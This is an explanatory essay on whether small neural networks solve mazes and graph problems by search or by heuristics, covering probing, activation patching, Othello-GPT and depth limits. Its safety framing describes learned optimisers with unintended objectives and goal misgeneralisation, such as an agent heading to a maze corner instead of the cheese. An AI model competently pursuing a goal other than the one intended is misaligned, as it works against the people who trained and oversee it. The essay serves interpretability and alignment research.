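# Heuristics versus search in small neural networks, and what this means for detecting search in larger ones

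## Why researchers look for search inside small networks

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training rather than instructions a person wrote, so nobody can tell from the code how it reaches an answer. Two networks can give the same answer in quite different ways. For tasks that seem to call for planning, such as mazes, puzzles and board games, one question is whether a network uses search or heuristics. Search means working out the consequences of possible actions, comparing those consequences with a goal and choosing an action. A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the current situation to an answer without working out consequences.

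Two small mazes show the difference. S marks the start, E the exit, # a wall and a dot open floor.

```
 Maze A      Maze B

#######     #######
#.....#     #.....#
#.###.#     #.###.#
#S...E#     #S..#E#
#######     #######
```

Suppose one network compares routes. In maze A, it finds that going right reaches the exit in four steps and that going up and around takes eight, so it goes right. A second network always steps to the open neighbouring square nearest the exit. It also goes right, so the two networks look equally good on maze A alone. Maze B has one extra wall, which turns the route to the right into a dead end. The first network now goes up and around. The second still goes right, reaches the dead end and steps back, but its rule then sends it into the dead end again, so it moves back and forth between the same two squares for ever.

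If every maze in training looked like maze A, the rule would have earned a perfect score. A shortcut is a heuristic that scores well on the training data but fails where the intended algorithm would succeed. A network may learn a shortcut because the training data never penalised it, or because the network lacks the capacity for anything better. For instance, it may be unable to carry out enough steps to follow an eight-step detour.

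### How a network computes

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Most networks arrange them in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, combines them according to its weights, and passes new activations to the next layer. A forward pass is one run from input to output. Training runs many examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the result as a learned algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps.

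Most language models are transformers, which are built around attention. A transformer reads its input as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head is a component that copies information from some positions in the row to another. In the standard picture, which *MURANO* (2026) summarises, all the heads read from and write to the residual stream, a shared channel that runs up through the layers. Each forward pass produces one token, which joins the input for the next pass.

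Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps (computations that must happen one after another) can go into a single token. A recurrent network feeds its activations back through the same layers, so its serial steps grow with the number of repetitions. A language model can also get more serial steps by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solves 96% of a set of maze pictures, and that frontier models solve them by converting the picture into a text grid and then enumerating paths step by step in writing. They use thousands of tokens to do this and give up when the path is too long for their token budget. Because this search takes place in the written reasoning, it doesn't show what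 the same models could do inside one forward pass. Nor could researchers have identified the method from the 96% solve rate alone.

The training distribution is the population of examples that the training data come from. Researchers often test a network outside this distribution, such as on larger mazes or mazes with the exit in an unusual place, because a shortcut and the intended algorithm are most likely to produce different results there.

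### Reading and editing activations

Behaviour on unusual mazes is indirect evidence, so researchers also look inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents the extra wall in maze B, a researcher would record its activations on thousands of mazes, label each maze by whether that square holds a wall, and fit a simple classifier. If the classifier works on new mazes, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a probe that seems to read "king safety" from the chess network AlphaZero but might be reading the number of pieces on the board, which correlates strongly with king safety.

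Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by removing it and checking what stops working. Researchers often replace the component's output with its average, but the average can be a value that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the empty centre. Substituting the component's output on another input of the same kind avoids this problem, but it requires suitable pairs of inputs.

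Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input, to see whether the output depends on it. With the mazes above, a researcher would run the network on maze B and save its activations, run it on maze A to see its normal choice, then run it on maze A again with one activation from maze B pasted in. If the network now goes up and around, that activation carried the information about the wall. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), pasting from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it finds activations sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting the other way finds those necessary to maintain it.

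### The concern about learned optimisers

Much of the interest in finding search comes from AI safety, and in particular from a paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. What counts is the algorithm and not the behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no optimisation; the person who designed it did. (Other researchers dispute whether this is the right definition of search.)

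Training is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights. If it produces a network that also searches, that network is a second optimiser with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. Nobody specifies its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good performance in training. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects instead.

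This is why it matters whether a network follows rules or searches. The rule-following network gets stuck in maze B, which is useless but harmless. A network that searches can solve mazes unlike those it was trained on, because it works out a new answer for each, but if its goal is wrong, it will pursue that goal just as competently.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that training would find search at all. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ different instances, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that can apply $x$ bits of search to each instance uses up $f(x)$ of that budget. Whatever remains goes into tuned heuristics, and training must spread it across all $N$ instances, whereas the network's own search goes entirely to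 the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. As $N$ grows the left-hand term shrinks and $x$ dominates. If search had a flat price of $c$ bits of training per bit of search, it would pay as soon as $N$ exceeded $c$. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and for present purposes the shakiest is that every instance needs its own policy. Mazes don't satisfy it. "Head towards the exit" carries over from one maze to the next, and the more of the training distribution a rule like that covers, the weaker the pull towards search.

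The 2019 paper deliberately offered theory instead of concrete cases. It argued that learned optimisers would appear mainly in more advanced systems, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one with the interpretability tools of the day.

Soon after, experiments showed part of what researchers had worried about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of randomly generated mazes. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and navigated to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but acts as if pursuing a different reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of maze task to Hubinger.

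Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later studied the internals of a network from that work, which had 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes, then checked the network's preferred move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Editing one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network towards a spot the researchers chose, though this did not work for every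 spot.

So a network can represent something like a goal, follow the wrong one, and respond when somebody edits that representation. These results don't demonstrate search, because a network could produce all of them either by comparing routes or by following rules that steer towards a marked position.

### The maze transformers

NicholasKees and janus proposed studying search directly. They complained that people worried about learned optimisers without a clear picture of what learned search would look like inside a network. They suggested training transformers on "searchy" data such as mazes or chess games, where good performance seems to require considering future paths, working out what traces a search process should leave, and testing for those traces. The longer-term hope is that researchers who have learned to recognise search in a model they can take apart will be able to look for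 it in large ones, although it is uncertain how far toy results transfer. If a network contains a general search procedure with separate machinery that supplies its target, researchers could also, in principle, align it by changing the target and leaving the procedure alone. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* recommends this in its subtitle, "Just Retarget The Search".

NicholasKees and janus weren't sure they would find search in transformers. Besides the cap on serial steps, they pointed out that a transformer's layers don't share weights, so a routine that a search needs repeatedly, such as evaluating positions, has to be learned separately at each depth where it occurs. Transformers might just be "a giant bag of heuristics". Learned search also might not look like a list of candidate moves. Human chess players often search over threats and constraints instead, and a test that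 expects explicit candidates would miss that kind of search.

In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) planned to try this with mazes. Their transformers receive each maze as a shuffled list of which squares connect to which, followed by a start and a target, and write the path one square at a time. The team hoped to find that the model represented later squares in the path before writing them, or explored several paths in parallel. They also planned to vary the size of the mazes and add loops, expecting a model that searches to cope better than one that relies on memorised patterns.

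The initial training mazes had no loops, so each had exactly one route from start to target. This makes the model easier to study, but it also means the model never has to compare two successful routes. It can find the route by crossing off dead ends until only one corridor remains, and the plan mentions a recurrent network that seems to solve maze images this way.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues reported the first results in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). Their best model, with about 9.6 million parameters, ended its path on the target in 99.2% of new 6×6 mazes without loops, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided passing through walls. On 7×7 mazes with forks, which were denser than anything in its training, fewer than 30% of its paths were exactly right, yet 98.4% still ended on the target. This looks more like the rule-following network than the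 route-comparing one, because the model reached the target even when it lost the route. However, a search procedure that works at the trained size and fails beyond it might produce the same results.

Probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the model's activations at a single token, and worked best at the second layer. In a smaller model trained on mazes without forks, one attention head consistently attended to the squares connected to the current one. These findings were correlational, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues described the evidence that the model relied on its map as suggestive but incomplete. Some other models in their sweep solved mazes well even though linear probes could not recover a map from them.

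The causal test came from Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer gathered the two ends of each connection at the punctuation mark that follows it in the list. Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations using a few features from a large learned set, and found features that stood for individual connections. Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make the model route its path through that connection, but switching connections off worked less well.

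One of the two models could not handle lists longer than those in its training. But when Spies and colleagues added an extra connection directly in its activations, in 35% of cases it acted as if the connection were in the maze. At least some of its failures on bigger mazes therefore came from how it read the input rather than how it found paths, so a failure outside the training distribution does not always prove that a model uses a shortcut.

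The maze transformers, then, have a map and use it. But the rule-following network in maze B needs a map too, since it must represent which neighbouring squares are open and where the exit is. Search and heuristics would differ in how the later layers turn the map into a choice at a fork, which Spies and colleagues did not trace.

The maze team had expected this might happen. In their plan, they called it "fairly plausible" that the models would learn no systematic search, and acknowledged that search might be beyond small models of this type. Researchers who study a toy model that never learned to search will learn in detail about heuristics instead. And if a new detection method finds no search in that model, they can't tell whether the method is weak or there was no search to find. More layers would help if the model had too few serial steps for the task, but if a simple rule scores well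 on the training mazes, researchers would have to change the mazes.

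## What counts as search and what counts as a heuristic

Even if someone traced exactly how a maze transformer chooses at a fork, they would still have to decide whether to call the method search. This is easy for Mazes A and B, where one network compares routes and the other follows a rule. But real networks can use many methods between these two, and people who write about them use "search", "planning" and "heuristic" in more than one way.

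### The terms

Search requires a network to compare the consequences of different actions, but look-ahead does not. A network looks ahead if it represents future states or moves and uses them to choose its current move, even if it considers only one line of play. Planning is look-ahead in which the network chooses several actions before taking the first.

The simplest kind of heuristic is a lookup, in which the network retrieves a stored answer to a particular input. NicholasKees and janus compare a book of optimal chess openings with a program that finds the same moves by searching. The program could be much shorter than the book, but it takes more computation to run. Lookup is one form of amortised computation, in which training finds good answers and leaves the results in the weights, so that the network can reproduce them without repeating the work. In another form, the network learns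 a general rule that sums up thousands of worked-out cases and applies it to new ones.

### One graph, several methods

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between them. In this one the edges run one way:

```
     2 → 3 → 4
   ↗
 1
   ↘
     5 → 6 → 7
```

A network reads the six edges in random order, followed by the start, vertex 1, and the goal, vertex 4. It has to name the first step, which is vertex 2. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposed graphs of this shape as a minimal test of planning. Several arms of equal length leave a central start, and one of them ends at the goal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that the first step is the hard part. Once the network is at vertex 2, only one edge leads onwards, so it can finish the path by looking up one edge at a time.

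*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) sets the same task on less regular graphs and measures each problem's difficulty by how far a solver has to look ahead. This distance is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver can rule out short branches quickly. It is three for the seven-vertex graph.

One possible rule uses only a vertex's degree, meaning how many edges it has, and steps to the neighbour with the most outgoing edges. The reasoning is that a vertex with more outgoing edges tends to lead to more places. Vertices 2 and 5 have one outgoing edge each, so the rule has to guess between them. If 5 also had an edge to an eighth vertex, the rule would always pick 5. If the goal were equally likely to be any of the three dead ends (4, 7 and 8), the rule would then be right two times in three without using any information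 about the goal, and wrong whenever the goal was 4.

Another rule returns the goal's neighbour. It finds the edge that ends at 4 and answers 3, which is wrong because 3 isn't adjacent to the start. But if every arm in training had only two edges, the vertex before the goal would always be the correct first step, so this shortcut would get a perfect score.

Breadth-first search works outwards from the start in rounds, reaching 2 and 5, then 3 and 6, then 4 and 7. If it records which first step led to each vertex, it can return the answer, 2, when it reaches 4.

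Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. Ma and Sojoudi studied it in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) because the algorithm has to choose among alternatives, remember what it has explored and backtrack when a branch fails. On the seven-vertex graph, it might visit vertices 5, 6 and 7, reach a dead end, return to 1 and then try 2. A language model could write out that exploration as a chain of thought, but a network that must give the correct first step immediately has to explore before it answers.

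Backward chaining starts at the goal, 4. It follows the edge ending at 4 back to 3, then the edge ending at 3 back to 2. Since 2 is a neighbour of the start, the answer is 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the straightforward solution, because only one path leads back from the goal, whereas a solver working from the start may have to examine every arm. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction in which a one-layer transformer writes out the path one vertex at a time, from the goal back to the root. If the task calls for the path from root to goal, the transformer traces it backwards and then reverses it.

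The rule that returns the goal's neighbour is backward chaining stopped after one step. A shortcut can therefore be the first step of a correct algorithm, and a network that did one more lookup would get the seven-vertex graph right.

The last method gives every vertex a set of vertices reachable from it. At first, each set holds only the vertices one step away. The method then expands all the sets at the same time by adding to each one the sets of the vertices already in it, and repeats this with the bigger sets.

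| Vertex | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

After one merge the network can already answer, because 4 is in the set for 2 but not in the set for 5. The advantage grows with distance. If the arms had nine edges, backward chaining would need eight lookups in a row to get from the goal to the first step. Reachable sets would need only three merges, because each merge doubles the distance they cover, from one edge to two, four and then eight.

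Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with $k$ layers, for $k \geq 3$, can do this up to a distance of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

edges. Four layers are enough for the seven-vertex graph and six for arms of nine edges. The proof shows that suitable weights exist and leaves open whether training would find them, although *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports evidence that some trained transformers use reachable sets.

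Computer scientists also use "heuristic" to mean an estimate that guides a search. The search algorithm A* keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the number of steps taken so far and $h$ is an estimate of the steps remaining. Suppose $h$ is 2 for vertex 2 and 6 for vertex 5. A* compares $1 + 2 = 3$ with $1 + 6 = 7$, goes to 2 and, if its later estimates are accurate too, reaches 4 without exploring beyond 5. With those two estimates swapped, A* may waste time on 5, 6 and 7, but it then returns to 2 and still finds the goal. The rule-following network got stuck in maze B because it used such an estimate, distance to the exit, without a search. With the same estimate, A* would have done some extra exploration but still reached the exit.

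### Properties to check separately

These methods don't divide cleanly into search and heuristics, so it helps to consider five properties separately: whether the network represents future states, whether it derives those states from a model of what actions do (here, the graph's edges), whether it compares alternatives, whether changing the goal changes its choice, and whether more computation lets it look further ahead. The table adds one more method, a network that has memorised the right first step for every start and goal on this one graph.

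| Method | Future states | From a model of actions | Compares alternatives | Goal changes choice | More computation, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree rule | One step | Yes | Yes, by degree | No | No |
| Goal's neighbour | One vertex | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Memorised answers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Breadth-first search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backward chaining | Yes | Yes | Not on this graph | Yes | Yes |
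| Reachable sets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single column is enough to identify search. The degree rule compares 2 with 5, but by their degree rather than by whether they lead to the goal. A network that has memorised its answers still responds to the goal, giving 2 when the goal is 4 and 5 when it is 7. To detect the memorisation, a researcher would have to change the edges. If 3 now leads to 7 and 6 leads to 4, the correct first step towards 4 is 5, but the memorising network still outputs 2. A network that works out future states from the edges would change its answer.

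Representing a future state is also limited evidence of search. A probe might find vertex 4 in the network's activations simply because 4 appears in the input as the goal. Finding vertex 3 would be stronger evidence, since singling it out should require following an edge, but the network might have followed only one.

Backward chaining is hard to classify under the definition of search. It looks ahead by using later vertices to choose the present step, but on this graph it never has to choose between options, because only one edge leads into each vertex. Ma and Sojoudi have a similar reservation about research on trees, where at most one path joins any two vertices, so there is little need for genuine search. If we add a vertex 8 with an edge to 3, the backward method has to follow both 2 and 8 or risk choosing the wrong one, and it becomes a search. The same circuit could then count as search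 on one graph and only as look-ahead on another.

Some properties are hard to test on some tasks or networks. In chess the goal is always checkmate, so researchers can't change it through the input. A feed-forward network always runs the same number of layers, so researchers have to compare it with a deeper network to test the effect of more computation. This is easier to test in a recurrent network because researchers can run it for longer.

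### Hard cases

Computing reachable sets looks less like search than breadth-first search does, because the network never tries a route and abandons it. It builds the sets for every vertex at once, including many it will never need, and uses the goal only at the end, when it checks which neighbour's set contains 4. This is still search, because the network computes where each first step leads and chooses one by comparing the results with the goal. NicholasKees and janus expected that a search might do much of its computation without reference to the target, although they thought a general-purpose search would rely on the target for a significant part of it.

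If the graph never changed, training could store the finished sets in the weights. The network would make the same comparison at the end and give the same answers, but it would be looking up the consequences. The only difference is whether the sets are computed during training or when the network runs, and a researcher could find out which by changing an edge.

The same problem arises when a network learns to copy the choices of a tree search, a program that explores possible moves and replies. The network might do this without looking ahead itself, much like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example. But chess has far too many positions to memorise, so a network that copies a chess program has to generalise. It could do so by learning better rules or by learning to do some of the search. Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside one chess network, so knowing how a network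 was trained isn't enough to tell whether it searches.

Some models choose the best of several options in one step. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and may output the top-scoring one. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label. NicholasKees and janus note that people don't seem to mean this when they worry about learned optimisers. The model compares options, but it needn't have predicted what any of them leads to. If it did predict the result of each action and compare that result with a goal, it would be doing a search one step deep. It can also be hard to tell where the looking ahead happens. If a network gives vertex 2 a score of 0.9 and vertex 5 a score of 0.1 and picks the higher, whether it searched depends on how it got the scores.

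A human grandmaster uses both search and heuristics. With one second for a move, a grandmaster probably calculates little and relies on impressions built up over years, many of which came from long calculation in earlier games. With ten minutes, the same player follows several lines of play and uses those impressions to decide which to ignore. NicholasKees and janus describe how strong players treat a familiar group of pawns as one unit, which helps them remember real positions but not random ones. A grandmaster's search may therefore operate on units that a beginner, or a researcher with a probe, wouldn't think to look for.

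### What a real collection of heuristics looks like

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on random legal games of Othello to predict legal moves. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's input is only a list of moves, but linear probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". Editing the activations to change what the probes read also changes which moves the network predicts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the probing with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. However, this is a representation of the current board, and search requires representing future positions.

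*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin, JackS and colleagues, 2024) found that the network works out the board using rules tied to particular squares. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A neuron in an earlier layer blocks this neuron when B4 is empty. The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires by mistake when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers correct the result.

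Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Neurons in just three of the layers detected about 75% of the 1,036 such patterns almost without error. Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

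Readers who replied to the post doubted that a bag of heuristics was a second-rate solution and suggested it might be close to the best the architecture allows. A person keeps track of the game by updating the board after each move. The transformer finishes computing the board only in its upper layers, too late for the lower layers to use it as the starting point for the next move, so it has to combine partial clues from all the moves at once.

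The rules may also have more structure than a bag of unrelated heuristics. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes a family of rules with a common form. Each rule checks whether a certain number of discs should flip in a certain direction before the line reaches a disc of the other colour. If one short procedure could generate nearly all the network's rules, it would be fair to call them an algorithm that the network implements separately for every square and direction.

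Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar arrangement in four ordinary language models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, problems such as 226 − 68 and patched in activations from other problems, such as 21 + 17. This identified a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The correct answer formed in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute it.

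Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and for 226 − 68 these increases add up to give 158 the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

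Removing all the neurons for one type of rule at a time lowered accuracy on the sums where that rule applied from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other sums. The model still solved many of these sums, partly because several unrelated rules support each answer. Its mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. More rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they contributed slightly less to the right answer.

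Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits used in column subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The researchers also chose the rule categories themselves by looking at the neurons.

Neither task needs search, so neither example shows heuristics taking its place. Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the current board, and Nikankin and colleagues agree that heuristics are enough to determine that. Othello-GPT never had to win, so it didn't need to work out its opponent's possible replies. In arithmetic, the alternative to a bag of heuristics is an exact procedure such as column subtraction, which doesn't involve comparing options. The results do show that a network can perform well by combining hundreds of crude rules, so good performance alone is poor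 evidence that a network uses a more systematic method.

### Does the distinction mislead?

Some alignment researchers think that asking whether a network searches or uses heuristics is the wrong question. A forward pass has a limited number of serial steps, so it can only approximate a long search, and every part of the approximation may look like a heuristic. On this view, search and heuristics are both sets of rules, and some sets approximate search better than others. Even a thermostat can be described either way, as following a rule about temperature or as searching over two options, up and down.

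A better definition of search might not make it easier to detect. Search can run over actions, outcomes or points in between, and it can generate options one by one or start with all of them and discard half at a time. A definition that covers all of these gives researchers little idea what to look for, and a narrower one may exclude the kind of search a network does. Finding a search might not reveal a goal, since its steps need not serve one consistent objective.

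Much of this seems right, but a search can be limited and still be precisely defined. With enough layers, reachable sets give exact answers up to a known distance and may fail beyond it. Researchers can measure that distance even if they disagree about whether to call the method search.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a network that could count as either search or a heuristic. The network, which had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, found paths from the root of a 16-vertex tree to a chosen end point with 99.7% accuracy on new trees. The first layer joined the two ends of each edge. Each of the five later layers could then move one edge back from the goal towards the root, so the network did backward chaining with a limit of five edges. To test this, the researchers replaced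 the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. The network still performed almost as well on paths of up to five edges.

On longer paths, the model traced pieces of the path in parallel, stored them at token positions it didn't otherwise need, and joined them up. It also favoured neighbours that weren't dead ends. This rule depends on what is one step ahead but not on where the goal is. It would be useless on the seven-vertex graph, since neither vertex 2 nor vertex 5 is a dead end.

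Brinkmann and colleagues' network applies the same step repeatedly, having learned it separately in several layers. Some sceptics had predicted that networks trained on problems such as mazes would not do this, because a transformer's layers don't share weights. This is one small network on an artificial task, so it tells us little about which methods a large language model would tend to use. The sceptics were right to expect a mixture, though. The network uses both backward chaining and a fallback rule, and a single label would hide one of them.

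Sceptics have suggested looking for smaller parts of a search, such as a step that scores options or one that eliminates them. This is close to checking the properties separately, and it has the same weakness. A network might represent future states in one place and respond to the goal through an unrelated rule elsewhere, and so pass both tests without using the future states to pursue the goal. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that changing the goal alters the network's choice by changing how it uses those future states.

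## Kinds of capacity, and whether scarcity favours heuristics or search

A network's capacity is what it could compute with some setting of its weights, and it can be limited in several ways. The network that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed could trace a path back through at most five edges because only five of its six layers could do the tracing. More layers might have raised that limit, but more weights in the same six layers might have made no difference.

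There are two plausible arguments about what small networks learn, with opposite conclusions. One is that a small network can't carry out a search, so it learns heuristics. The other is that a small network has no room for hundreds of heuristics, so it learns a search procedure, which takes up less space.

### What a network can run short of

A network's parameter count, the number of weights it has, limits how much it can store, whether rules, memorised answers or a procedure. Its width, the number of activations each token carries from one layer to the next, limits how much it can hold at once about the current problem. Its depth, the number of layers, limits how many serial steps it can take, although a recurrent network can take more by repeating its layers without adding weights.

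Parameter count depends on both width and depth. Turning one list of 512 numbers into another of the same length takes 512 × 512 weights, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, while doubling the depth doubles the total. A network with 24 layers of width 512 therefore has about as many weights as one with 6 layers of width 1,024.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) measured how differently such networks can perform. They trained transformers to read a list of rearrangements of five objects and give, after each one, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. One series of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each size, they recorded the longest list that the best training run could handle with at least 95% accuracy.

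According to the fitted curves, a network with 6 layers and width 512 can handle about 23 rearrangements. Doubling its width raises that to about 30, while quadrupling its depth, which adds about as many weights, raises it to about 310. The task involves no search, because there are no options to choose between, but like a search it has many steps that depend on earlier ones.

Width imposes a different limit. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of finding two vertices with edges running both ways between them. Each token starts with one vertex's list of connections, a yes or no for every vertex in the graph. The researchers proved that the product of width, numerical precision, number of attention heads and number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of vertices. A token too narrow for its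 list must lose some edges, possibly including one needed for the answer. If every vertex has only a few edges, a much narrower network is enough, because each token can hold the names of its vertex's neighbours instead of the full list. In practice, transformers that process graphs tend to be wider than the number of vertices, so width is often plentiful.

### How many layers a path needs

Theorists often compare transformers with circuits, which are arrangements of simple logic gates without loops. All the gates in one layer of a circuit can work at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the one before. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that each attention layer is likewise one stage of parallel computation.

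TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal summarise earlier proofs that every transformer of fixed depth is limited to problems in TC0. The class includes some useful arithmetic, and they describe a seven-layer transformer that divides small integers. TC0 is weak because the number of serial steps can't grow with the size of the problem.

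Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether any path leads from one vertex to another. A network that chooses its first step by search has to solve this problem for the neighbours of the starting vertex. Widely believed conjectures imply that connectivity lies outside TC0, though nobody has proved that it does. If the conjectures are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve connectivity on graphs of every size.

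That still leaves open what a given transformer can do on graphs up to a certain size. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that depth only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices, which means adding a fixed number of layers each time the graph doubles in size. Their construction computes reachable sets by doubling, and each round takes two layers. One layer checks every triple of vertices to see whether the first reaches the second and the second reaches the third. The next layer marks the first and third as connected if any vertex in the middle works. With $m$ rounds, enough for paths of up to $2^m$ edges, the whole transformer has

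$$18 + 2m$$

layers. Most of the 18 extra layers work out which position in the input stands for which pair or triple.

With 32 layers, the depth of a small Llama 3.1 model, this is enough for any graph of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limit is about 2.1 billion vertices. But the construction also needs an extra token for every triple of vertices, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices. It needs so few serial steps because it does so much work in parallel.

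Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reached a similar result by treating each layer as a round of messages between computers with little memory. Depth need only grow with the logarithm of the longest distance between connected vertices, rather than with the size of the graph. They also argued that narrow transformers can't do much better. That argument rests on a conjecture that the low-memory computers need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large ring of vertices from two rings half the size.

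They tested the idea on a task that requires following a chain of references. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last letter is *a*. One hop goes back to the previous *a* and takes the letter after it, *b*. A second hop goes from that *b* to the one before it and again takes the next letter, *c*. Following $k$ hops seems to require $k$ steps, but a transformer can do it with

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

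layers, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Trained transformers showed much the same pattern. Those with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, those with five on up to 8 and those with six on all the lengths tested, up to 16. Wider networks still needed more layers for more hops.

The table compares these two constructions with a network like Brinkmann and colleagues', in which the first layer joins up the edges and each later layer moves back one edge.

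| Path length | One edge per layer | Chain of hops | Connectivity by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 | 26 |
| 128 | 129 | 9 | 32 |

The depths in the last two columns are sufficient, but a better construction might need fewer layers. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a trained network searched graphs with six layers, well below any depth in the last column. For small networks, the fixed overhead matters as much as the logarithmic term, and moving one edge at a time can need fewer layers on short paths.

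Extra width can reduce the number of attention layers a transformer needs without removing the serial steps. Yehudai and colleagues proved that two attention layers can tell one ring from two if the width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The first layer copies every edge into a single token, and the MLP, which processes each token separately, then solves the problem. But the proof assumes the MLP can compute any function, so the serial steps happen inside it and aren't counted as layers. Sanford and colleagues make the same assumption, so their lower limit on depth is a limit on rounds of communication, and it applies only to networks too narrow to gather the graph in one place. Merrill and Sabharwal counted ordinary layers and found that a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

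### Adding steps by writing or repeating

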